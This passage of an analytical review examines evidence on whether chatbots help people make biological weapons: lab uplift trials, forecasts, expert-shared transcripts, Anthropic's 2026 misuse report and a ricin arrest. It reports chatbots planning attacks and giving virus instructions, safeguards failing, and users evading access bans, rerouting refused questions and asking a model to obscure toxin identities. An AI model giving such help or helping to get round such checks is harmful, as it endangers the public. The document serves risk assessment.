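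After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined results from all five tasks. It assumes that a model's effects on different tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and almost certainly didn't transform what they could do.

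### How many people the trial needed

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. To have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large, they needed about 75 people in each group, and they recruited slightly more. But the tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

Suppose the models had truly doubled the internet group's success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For the usual two-sided test and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

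(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320

The first bracket comes from the chosen levels of significance and power. The second measures how much the two success rates vary by chance. The last figure is the square of the gain to be detected, so detecting half the gain takes about four times as many people. The trial had less than a quarter of the 320 people per group it would have needed. The researchers used a one-sided test, which would still have required about 250 per group. They calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly a doubling of the success rate.

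The trial was therefore poorly suited to detecting a doubling of novices' success, though it could test fairly well for the much larger gain its designers had expected. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven, so a gain of twenty points is very unlikely.

The top of the interval is also below the threshold that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposed in 2025 for his own warning. That threshold was AI enabling an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus. The comparison is rough, because participants had only eight weeks and most hadn't finished their degrees. Still, people who issue warnings rarely name a number and then help run an experiment whose result falls below it.

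### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 completed a harmless three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in o1's favour about one time in four, and the researchers acknowledged that they had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

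An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process video and sound, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This stopped with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should stop seeking statistical significance and instead describe in detail how people use a model and where they get stuck. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but governments still need large trials to find out whether models raise novices' success rate by two percentage points or by twenty.

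They also recommended tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a trial can't detect much benefit from a model if most people succeed without it. But tasks that are too hard can produce a floor effect, as they did in RAND's study and then in Active Site's trial. Their suggestion of splitting the work into independent segments is better, because people who fail one segment can still attempt the next. Every participant then provides some evidence about every part of the work.

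### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for novices with the internet alone and 27% for those with models.

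The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. They mostly overestimated how well novices would do unaided. The gap between their two medians was ten points, close to the superforecasters' eight and smaller than the whole sample's fifteen. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

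The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% beforehand to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They did treat the trial as relevant, and said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without.

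After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low, because models are improving very quickly and the forecasters, who had just overestimated one result, may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues pointed out that scores on written biology tests have tended to outpace near-term forecasts.

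### Righetti's case for regular trials

In a personal post published by METR, Righetti drew several lessons from running the trial, the first of which was about timing. A company may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was under way. He proposed running a large trial about twice a year, alongside the quick tests that companies already use, to check whether scores on those tests predict what people can do.

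This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. An open-weight model would need its trial beforehand.

Righetti thought skilled staff were a bigger obstacle than money. Four people had worked on the trial for more than a year, but it cost only $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology test questions cost to produce. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 320 people in each group would cost about $8 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

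He also warned that a trial may underestimate what a model can do for a determined person. The results depend on the participants' skill in using the model as well as the model's ability, and 40% of the people with models never gave one a picture of their work. The caution is fair, but people who issue warnings could use it to dismiss any null result. Repeating the trial with some participants thoroughly trained to use the models beforehand would show how much that skill matters.

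### Novices at a computer

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the second trial with SecureBio. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight kinds of biology problem, from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models did better than novices with only the web on seven of the eight. Zhang and colleagues described the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

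The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. People have compared 4.16 with the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, but that estimate is a ratio of success rates. The fair comparison is between about 3.5 and about 1.4, which is still a large difference.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objected that 17% is still a low score. The score is low, but the questions were very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists with the web had averaged about 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had no models, so these results don't show that a novice with a model can match an expert with one.

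A more serious limitation is that the trial had only 57 participants. Just ten of them, all from fields outside science and engineering, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so each could serve as their own comparison, though ten people may not be typical. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do a coding task with or without models.

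Models gave no benefit on only one kind of problem, a long virology exercise on which people with the web scored 58% and people with models scored 53%. Everyone had been given the key scientific paper for this exercise, and the researchers suspected that models had less to add because nobody had to find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result may mean little.

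Zhang and colleagues were too quick to condemn the models' safeguards. They wrote that most participants reported little difficulty in getting dangerous information, but their figure, 89.6%, is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Some of these participants may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. Still, the safeguards clearly failed to stop most people from doing the tasks.

### Why a test and a laboratory can disagree

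In a laboratory, unlike on a written test, people have to turn an answer into a result, and one bad answer can ruin a week's work rather than lose a single mark. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, points out that a correct protocol can still fail because a novice doesn't know which setting to use or how to recover after adding the wrong amount.

Some knowledge is also easier to show than to write down. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, people with access to models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without access became more confident that a model would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

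The two trials also left different amounts of room for improvement. Novices with only the web got about 5% of the computer problems right, while 55% of those in the laboratory trial managed to grow cells, a rate that even a perfect model could not have doubled. The laboratory trial's main measure had plenty of room for improvement, but it required success at three tasks, so a model that helped with only two of them might not have raised it at all.

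About 14 people with models produced the harmless virus, compared with about nine without. People could start that task only after growing cells, so those who produced the virus needed only the DNA task to complete the core sequence. Just four of the roughly 14 with models completed the DNA task.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay that compares the two trials, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It describes a scenario in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, then pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out, so the novice's clumsiness would no longer matter. Neither trial tested this. Such a laboratory might notice a suspicious order, so these businesses' checks on their customers may matter as much as the quality of the model's design.

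### The argument about tacit knowledge

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the laboratory result as confirmation that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The Connected Ideas Project took the first view, stressing that "biology isn't just text" and depends on muscle memory and timing. The main result fits both explanations, because novices would fail under either one.

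The results for each task already gave reasons to doubt the first explanation. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, although the work depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye. Fewer than one in five completed the DNA assembly task, which starts with a problem that people can solve at a desk. If clumsiness had been the main obstacle, more novices would probably have succeeded at assembling DNA than at growing cells.

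Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimated that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months to learn, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accepted that the expert judgement needed to diagnose such failures is a real barrier, but thought that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience alone as a barrier. They cited high-school students who pick up laboratory skills quickly and the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022.

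Most of those students had teachers, but a lone attacker would not. The trial still supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills, since about four in five people passed the liquid-handling task without teaching. It gives less support to the idea that novices can quickly learn to run a whole procedure, because about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues' argument also depends on the premise that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, but Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests that attackers have usually needed more.

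If expert judgement is the real barrier, it matters whether models can provide it. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the company Gamow Labs gave models the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to make a better choice. The criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so a model lost marks for making a different choice, even a sensible one. Still, this looks like the kind of judgement that a novice would most need from a chatbot.

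### The participants' notebooks

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the DNA task, using the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts of participants with access to models. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This part needed no manual skill, so the researchers had expected models to be especially useful with it.

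Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choice, though many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so nearly four in five appeared to have known what to do but failed to carry it out. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 of the 60 had picked a combination that could not work. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

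That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, instead of 21% (12 out of 56). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were attempting something that could not have worked however skilled they were. The transcripts help explain why, since the models often gave wrong advice.

This is strong evidence against the claim that hands-on skill was the only barrier, at least for this task. It also makes the contrast between the two February trials less clear, because novices in the laboratory struggled with a step they could have done at a computer, the kind models were supposed to be good at. Most of the people who produced the virus failed to complete the full sequence of tasks because of the DNA task, so bad advice on that task may have contributed heavily to the null result.

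But 41% probably overestimates how well novices in general would do at the lab work. The 29 people who got the choice right may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and some of the other 31 would surely have made mistakes in the lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can tell how many.

The reanalysis also covered only the group with models, so it can't measure uplift. The internet group did slightly better on the task, but the reanalysis didn't check their notebooks, so it's unclear whether they made better choices or carried out the work better. The model may not have been at fault for every bad choice, since some participants may have asked vague questions or left out information it needed. The finding concerns a single task, and manual skill may have been the main obstacle in others.

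Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and that they coped better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models. If better advice had put all 60 people on a workable plan, and 41% of them had still succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, for the reason just given, and assumes that people would have followed the advice. The researchers wrote only that future studies "could find greater uplift". Testing a model on old questions shows how its advice has improved, but measuring how many more novices would succeed with it requires a new trial.

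### Novices or experts

Some critics think researchers are measuring uplift for the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If governments wait until a trial with novices finds a large effect, people with partial training may already have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers also often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

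The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. That would mean 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. Such a large difference is plausible because novices succeed so rarely. If one novice in 100,000 could manage a real attack, an expert would need only a 1.5% chance of success.

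This calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to do harm, and nobody knows whether they are. It also leaves out people between novice and expert, such as those with a biology degree who lack one particular skill. They far outnumber experts with doctorates, and a model that makes up for the missing skill could help them more than it would help a complete beginner. Studies of this group would probably be the most useful to run next.

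Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much in experience that random assignment may easily put the stronger ones in one group. A crossover design would help. Each expert would do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and half would start with the model. Researchers could then compare each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices.

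The companies' trials with experts have so far scored written work, and Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview found a clear gain. That gain may not extend to laboratory work, because good written answers didn't reliably lead to success in the laboratory trial. But novices often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. Experts are better at that, so a null result for novices is weak evidence of how much the same models would have helped someone who already knew the work.

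## The chatbot transcripts and misuse reports of 2026

Volunteers in uplift trials mean no harm, so the trials can't show who would turn to a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Two reports in 2026 gave some evidence from outside the laboratory. In April, the New York Times published an investigation of alarming answers that chatbots had given experts and mentioned a suspected poison plotter in India who had consulted ChatGPT. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Nobody had measured how much the chatbots helped in any of these cases, but many people who repeated the stories wrote as if someone had.

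### More than a dozen conversations

On 29 April, The New York Times reported that experts had shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations about obtaining genetic material, turning it into a weapon and releasing it in public. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described one from the summer of 2025, when an AI company had hired him to test a model before its release. The chatbot told him how to make a known pathogen harder to treat, then planned an attack with it. Relman said it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, so outsiders can't repeat his test.

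Kevin Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT classroom exercise, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist had received about 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus from a past pandemic. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have helped someone considerably.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the suggestions for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google also said that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests.

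The transcripts have the same weakness as evidence of uplift as the 2023 exercises, because nobody compared them with what the same people could have found without a chatbot. The newspaper could have made a rough comparison cheaply by asking a virologist to answer the same questions from the web and the scientific literature, then giving the seven reviewers both sets of answers without saying which was which. That would also have tested Google's claim that its chats with Esvelt contained only public information, which readers must now take on trust.

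The reviewers were also judging text. RAND's study showed that a team can believe it has the information it needs and still write a very poor plan. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, similarly distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail, and showing that requires no comparison group. But they don't show how often safeguards fail, and nobody reported how many conversations the experts held to get these dozen or so transcripts.

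The transcripts do add something to the evidence of 2023, because the earlier exercises were mostly about obtaining a virus, whereas several of these conversations were about using one. Kuhn said that experienced attackers often struggle less with making a virus than with "turning it into a weapon". If he is right, help with that step fits 1a3orn's blocker principle better than another laboratory protocol would. RAND's comparison of operations scores had provided weak evidence of such help from one model, though its researchers attributed the difference to chance. The transcripts are a reason to repeat that comparison with newer models.

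Relman's remark about unasked questions also matters because a search engine mostly returns what people ask for, and novices often don't know what to ask. But Relman is an expert, and his questions may have steered the chatbot towards better answers than a novice would get. In the 2025 laboratory trial, many novices with chatbots still chose materials that could not work.

### Five groups of scientists

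Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud and surveillance. The five biology cases involved working scientists. Anthropic said it was not claiming that they "intended harm", and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Help from Claude | Safety filters |
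|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing, from weaker models | Kept the work off stronger models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and design software | Largely did not block it |
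| Redesigning toxins by computer | Design work and progress reports | Largely did not block it |

Anthropic established that these people used Claude and evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries, and that their research was "dual-use", meaning it could serve medicine or weapons. The work on the mosquito-borne virus was planned for a military research institute. The bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus in its laboratory. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

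In its chapter on hacking, the report defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. It doesn't apply this measure to biology. Its only explicit estimate there is for the bird flu researcher, whose uplift Anthropic called "primarily clerical assistance" with data analysis and with thinking up and designing studies. The company based this on the conversations and on what it knew about the two weaker models. The estimate is believable, but nobody compared the researcher's progress with that of a similar group without Claude.

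The poxvirus application is the clearest sign of time saved, because a scientist usually takes far longer than an hour to draft one. But drafting an application faster doesn't necessarily speed up laboratory work. In the first case, the research continued even though Claude had refused to help with the application, so the group evidently didn't depend on that help. The group used a service set up to send refused questions to another company's model. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered.

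None of the five cases involved a novice, although the warnings of 2023 were mostly about people without training. Novices may still have tried, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and expected its filters to stop people who openly stated a wish to cause harm. Those filters were meant to keep novices from re-creating known weapons, and Anthropic said the two toxin projects had passed largely unhindered "by design". Readers could have judged the original warning much better if the company had also reported how many apparently untrained people its filters had stopped.

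Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that state-linked groups were doing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its controls. It did not take its five cases as a sign that an attack aided by Claude was imminent.

### Weapons programmes or ordinary science

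Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. He said the pathogens were already a public health problem in parts of the world and that the US military also studies infectious diseases. To judge the research's purpose, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

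Koblentz accepted that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists in a blocked country have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European counterparts. This objection is strong for the poxvirus and venom cases but weaker for the last one. A ban on users in some countries doesn't explain why someone would want vague descriptions in a progress report, though ordinary secrecy about unfinished research might.

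Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have*, noted that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over concerns about AI companies' behavior. Anthropic had another commercial interest, since the same report accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude through similar networks of resellers. Tighter control over access would therefore benefit the company even if every biologist in the report were harmless. None of this makes the cases false, but it is a good reason for somebody outside the company to examine the underlying conversations.

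### The arrest in Gujarat

The Indian case is closer to what people feared in 2023, because Gujarat police accuse the suspect, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad, of trying to make the poison ricin for a branch of Islamic State. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* dates his arrest to 7 November 2025, while the New York Times put it in August. Prosecutors charged him and two other men in May 2026.

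A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches with AI-written answers. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment.

The chatbot was only one of several sources of help for the suspect, who had a medical degree. According to The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot*, investigators found that a handler abroad had sent him instructions through an encrypted messaging service. ThePrint reported that poisons such as ricin were also common in the group's own literature. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), a short account of the charges, mentions foreign handlers but no chatbot.

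A source close to the investigation told ThePrint soon after the arrest that the doctor had started the process but not completed it, and that laboratories were still testing the material's purity. The same source said the process "seemed to be perfect". If so, the doctor could have learned it from his handler, the web, the chatbot or his own training. Investigators haven't published the chat records, which might settle the question if they showed ChatGPT correcting a mistake or supplying a step his handler had left out.

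Ricin plots are also much older than chatbots. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties, because the people involved generally made crude, impure material. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so even a successful plot would be weak evidence about whether chatbots could help someone start a pandemic.

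That count comes to a little under one plot a year, which is too few for a change in the rate to show up quickly. If chatbots doubled the rate, there would be only about an even chance that the increase would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level after five years. Investigators would learn more, and sooner, by examining what each plotter asked and did with the answers.

### Bolder claims in the retelling

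Some of the strongest wording came from people who had read Anthropic's report before publication. In Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company didn't know whether the research on the mosquito-borne virus "was meant to be weaponised".

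Volz reported Anthropic's uncertainty clearly, but called the cases "potential plots", a phrase that fits the Indian arrest much better than a grant application. He also wrote that tests had shown the previous year's models couldn't meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, but Anthropic had limited this claim to help for "a sophisticated user". The limit matters because in 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people with only basic training.

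Some other outlets dropped the uncertainty. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opened by saying researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* was more careful in its text than in its headline. Elgan (2026) strayed furthest from the evidence by titling a newsletter *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, when the scientists' aims were unknown. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept closer to the report, writing that the research "could potentially aid" weapons development.

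The April transcripts had gone through the same process. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that a model had given Relman "viable instructions", but nobody had tested them. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* kept the experts' view that a major attack remained unlikely.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*. The entry's software-written explanation classifies the New York Times story as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the Indian arrest indicates "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm", with AI in a "pivotal" role. But the police had intervened before anyone was poisoned, and nobody had shown that the chatbot made a difference. Such an entry may do more lasting damage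 than a headline, because researchers who count entries could mistake one newspaper story for a recorded case of harm, much as readers in 2023 could mistake repeated citations of the MIT classroom exercise for separate evidence.

Politicians and policy specialists used the September report to argue for regulation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts but objected that it had acted voluntarily and that no US policy required companies to assess their models for such risks. His point doesn't depend on whether these scientists were building weapons. The case for Weber's proposal to limit advanced biological tools to trusted researchers depends more on how much the models help, because the limit would also shut out many legitimate scientists.

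*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) discusses the report alongside a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Because that answer covers both present and future risk, the figure doesn't show how many experts thought AI already increased it. The experts were most concerned about states and less-skilled attackers, whereas Anthropic's five cases all involved people who already had scientific skills.

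### What cases and trials can each show

Observed cases can correct the assumptions researchers build into trials. RAND had to invent its attackers, and Active Site's participants were mostly students who worked alone in a laboratory provided for them. Police say the Indian suspect had a medical degree, a handler and accomplices. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had colleagues and research institutions, and some looked for another model when Claude refused. A trial that gives each participant one chatbot and no outside advice may therefore miss how people would use these tools.

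Only a comparison with people working without a chatbot can show whether the chatbot made a difference. A suspect who consulted one might have got just as far without it, and as chatbot use grows, more criminals will have used one whether or not it helped them. Even if a plotter one day completes a weapon after talking to a chatbot, investigators may not know whether he needed its help.

Detection of cases is also uneven. Police caught the Indian suspect through a tip-off, and Anthropic can see only what happens on its own systems. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, its developer can't see the conversations, so the models with the weakest controls may account for the fewest observed cases. Trials don't have this problem, because researchers can give participants any model and record every question.

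Researchers could use the cases to choose whom to study next. A trial could recruit people with medical or other scientific training but no experience of the task, let some of them consult a human adviser and several models, and compare them with others who have only the adviser and the web. The trial would be a harmless version of the situation Indian police described and would measure what a chatbot adds for someone who already has other help.

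## Which warnings fitted the models of their time

By late 2026, researchers had published enough trials to check many of the claims made since 2023 about chatbots and biological weapons. Claims that played down the danger usually fit the evidence on the models of their day better, but the people who gave warnings were more accurate about how models would develop. Hardly anyone said how fast that would happen, though Amodei named a period, which ended in July 2026.

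| Who and when | Claim | Models it covered | Public evidence then | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Chatbots can guide students to known pandemic viruses | GPT-4 and other chatbots of the day | One classroom hour, no web-only group | No better attack plans in RAND's study; small, non-significant gains in OpenAI's |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Models help with some steps, unreliably | Models of mid-2023 | A summary of private tests | The same two studies, which fit the claim |
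| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that models without guardrails will fill in every missing step | Models of July 2025 to July 2026 | The same summary, plus growth in computing | Much better written work; no significant gain in laboratory work with mid-2025 models |
| Gopal and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Future open models will help people cause pandemics | None named | 17 people, no web-only group | No significant uplift from Llama 3, according to Meta, which gave almost no figures |
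| RAND's announcement, January 2024 | Existing models do not increase the operational risk | All existing models | Twelve main teams using two chatbots or the web | Small gains for experts using GPT-4 without refusals |
| Marcus, February 2024 | Results for GPT-4 can't clear GPT-5 | GPT-5 | OpenAI's trial | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 would help novices |
| NTIA, July 2024 | No current model gives uplift over the web | Every model of mid-2024 | RAND's study of older models | OpenAI judged in September that o1-preview could help experts plan |
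| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, December 2024 | The evidence does not support popular concerns | Models of 2024 | Four studies, two with published comparisons | Written plans scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without |
| Ouagrham-Gormley, since before chatbots | Information can't replace hands-on skill | Any | Histories of weapons programmes | Few novices finished the laboratory tasks, but many failed through wrong choices at the desk |
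| Anthropic, May 2025 | Can't rule out that Opus 4 helps novices make a weapon | Claude Opus 4 | A small trial of written plans | No significant gain in a laboratory trial that included Opus 4 |

Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 came closest to being properly tested, because participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could use that model. Towards the end, they could also use GPT-5. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had released GPT-5 with extra safeguards for much the same reason. The trial suggests that both models were less useful to novices than the companies had feared. But the companies had to decide before anyone knew the result, so the trial doesn't show that their caution was a mistake.

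### Amodei's forecast after its deadline

Amodei told the Senate there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years and without appropriate guardrails, AI would supply all the missing expertise for a large-scale attack. Nothing published by December 2026 shows that models could do this by July 2026. They had come much closer than in 2023, but nobody has run the trial that would settle whether they could.

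For the warning to come true on the narrow reading, some model had to help reliably with every difficult step once its safeguards were off. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed from start to finish. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview that year suggests they had not quite reached that point, since graders found no fully viable plan, even among those written by experts who used the model. By September, just after the deadline, Anthropic thought its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, but that falls short of supplying all the missing pieces. Anthropic could settle whether the warning came true on this reading by publishing how its 2023 and 2026 models did on the steps Amodei had in mind.

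On the broader reading, the forecast also required that people without the expertise be able to use the help. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the start of the forecast period with the companies' separate content filters off, which is fairly close to Amodei's condition about guardrails. Only four of the 77 novices who had models finished the core tasks. On this reading, the forecast had not come true by the summer of 2025, and nobody knows whether it had by the summer of 2026. The absence of an attack is very weak evidence either way, because Amodei forecast an ability and the leading companies added guardrails.

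His forecast is also hard to score because "substantial risk" doesn't specify a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event didn't happen and "substantial risk" meant one chance in three, Amodei scores 0.11, much better than that baseline. If it meant 60%, as his later remark that the risks were "likely" suggests, he scores 0.36, which is worse than the baseline.

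### The same test for the critics

NTIA's claim covered every existing model, which a study of two chatbots from the previous summer couldn't support. The claim may still have been true of novices in July 2024. Within two months, OpenAI reached a different judgment about experts using o1-preview, though NTIA could not have known about an unreleased model.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* holds up better because most of its claims were about the state of the evidence. Its advice to concentrate on models made for biology has held up less well. Four months later, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, outscored most of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Zuckerberg's argument that models learn from information already on the internet has also held up less well. Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had internet access, but they did much better on most kinds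 of biology problem when they also had models.

Ouagrham-Gormley made the most successful prediction among the critics. She warned in 2023 that people who forecast a technology's effects forget the difficulties its users face. Two years later, most forecasters overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in a laboratory. She was less right about the reason, at least for the DNA task, where bad advice seems to have mattered as much as poor manual skill.

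None of these critics said when they expected to be proved right, so nobody can score their claims as strictly as Amodei's. A sceptic could have predicted in 2023 that no trial published by July 2026 would show chatbots helping an extra ten novices in every hundred to finish such laboratory work. That prediction would have been correct, partly because no second trial on that scale had appeared.

### How long a null result lasts

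The laboratory trial held its last session on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the result mostly reflects models that were already available in June. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

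The earlier studies were about as dated, or more so, when they appeared. RAND published about half a year after its teams had used their chatbots, and OpenAI published its trial more than ten months after GPT-4 came out. Models can improve a lot in a few months. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, accuracy on OpenAI's questions about releasing a biological weapon rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 80% with o1, which came out four months later.

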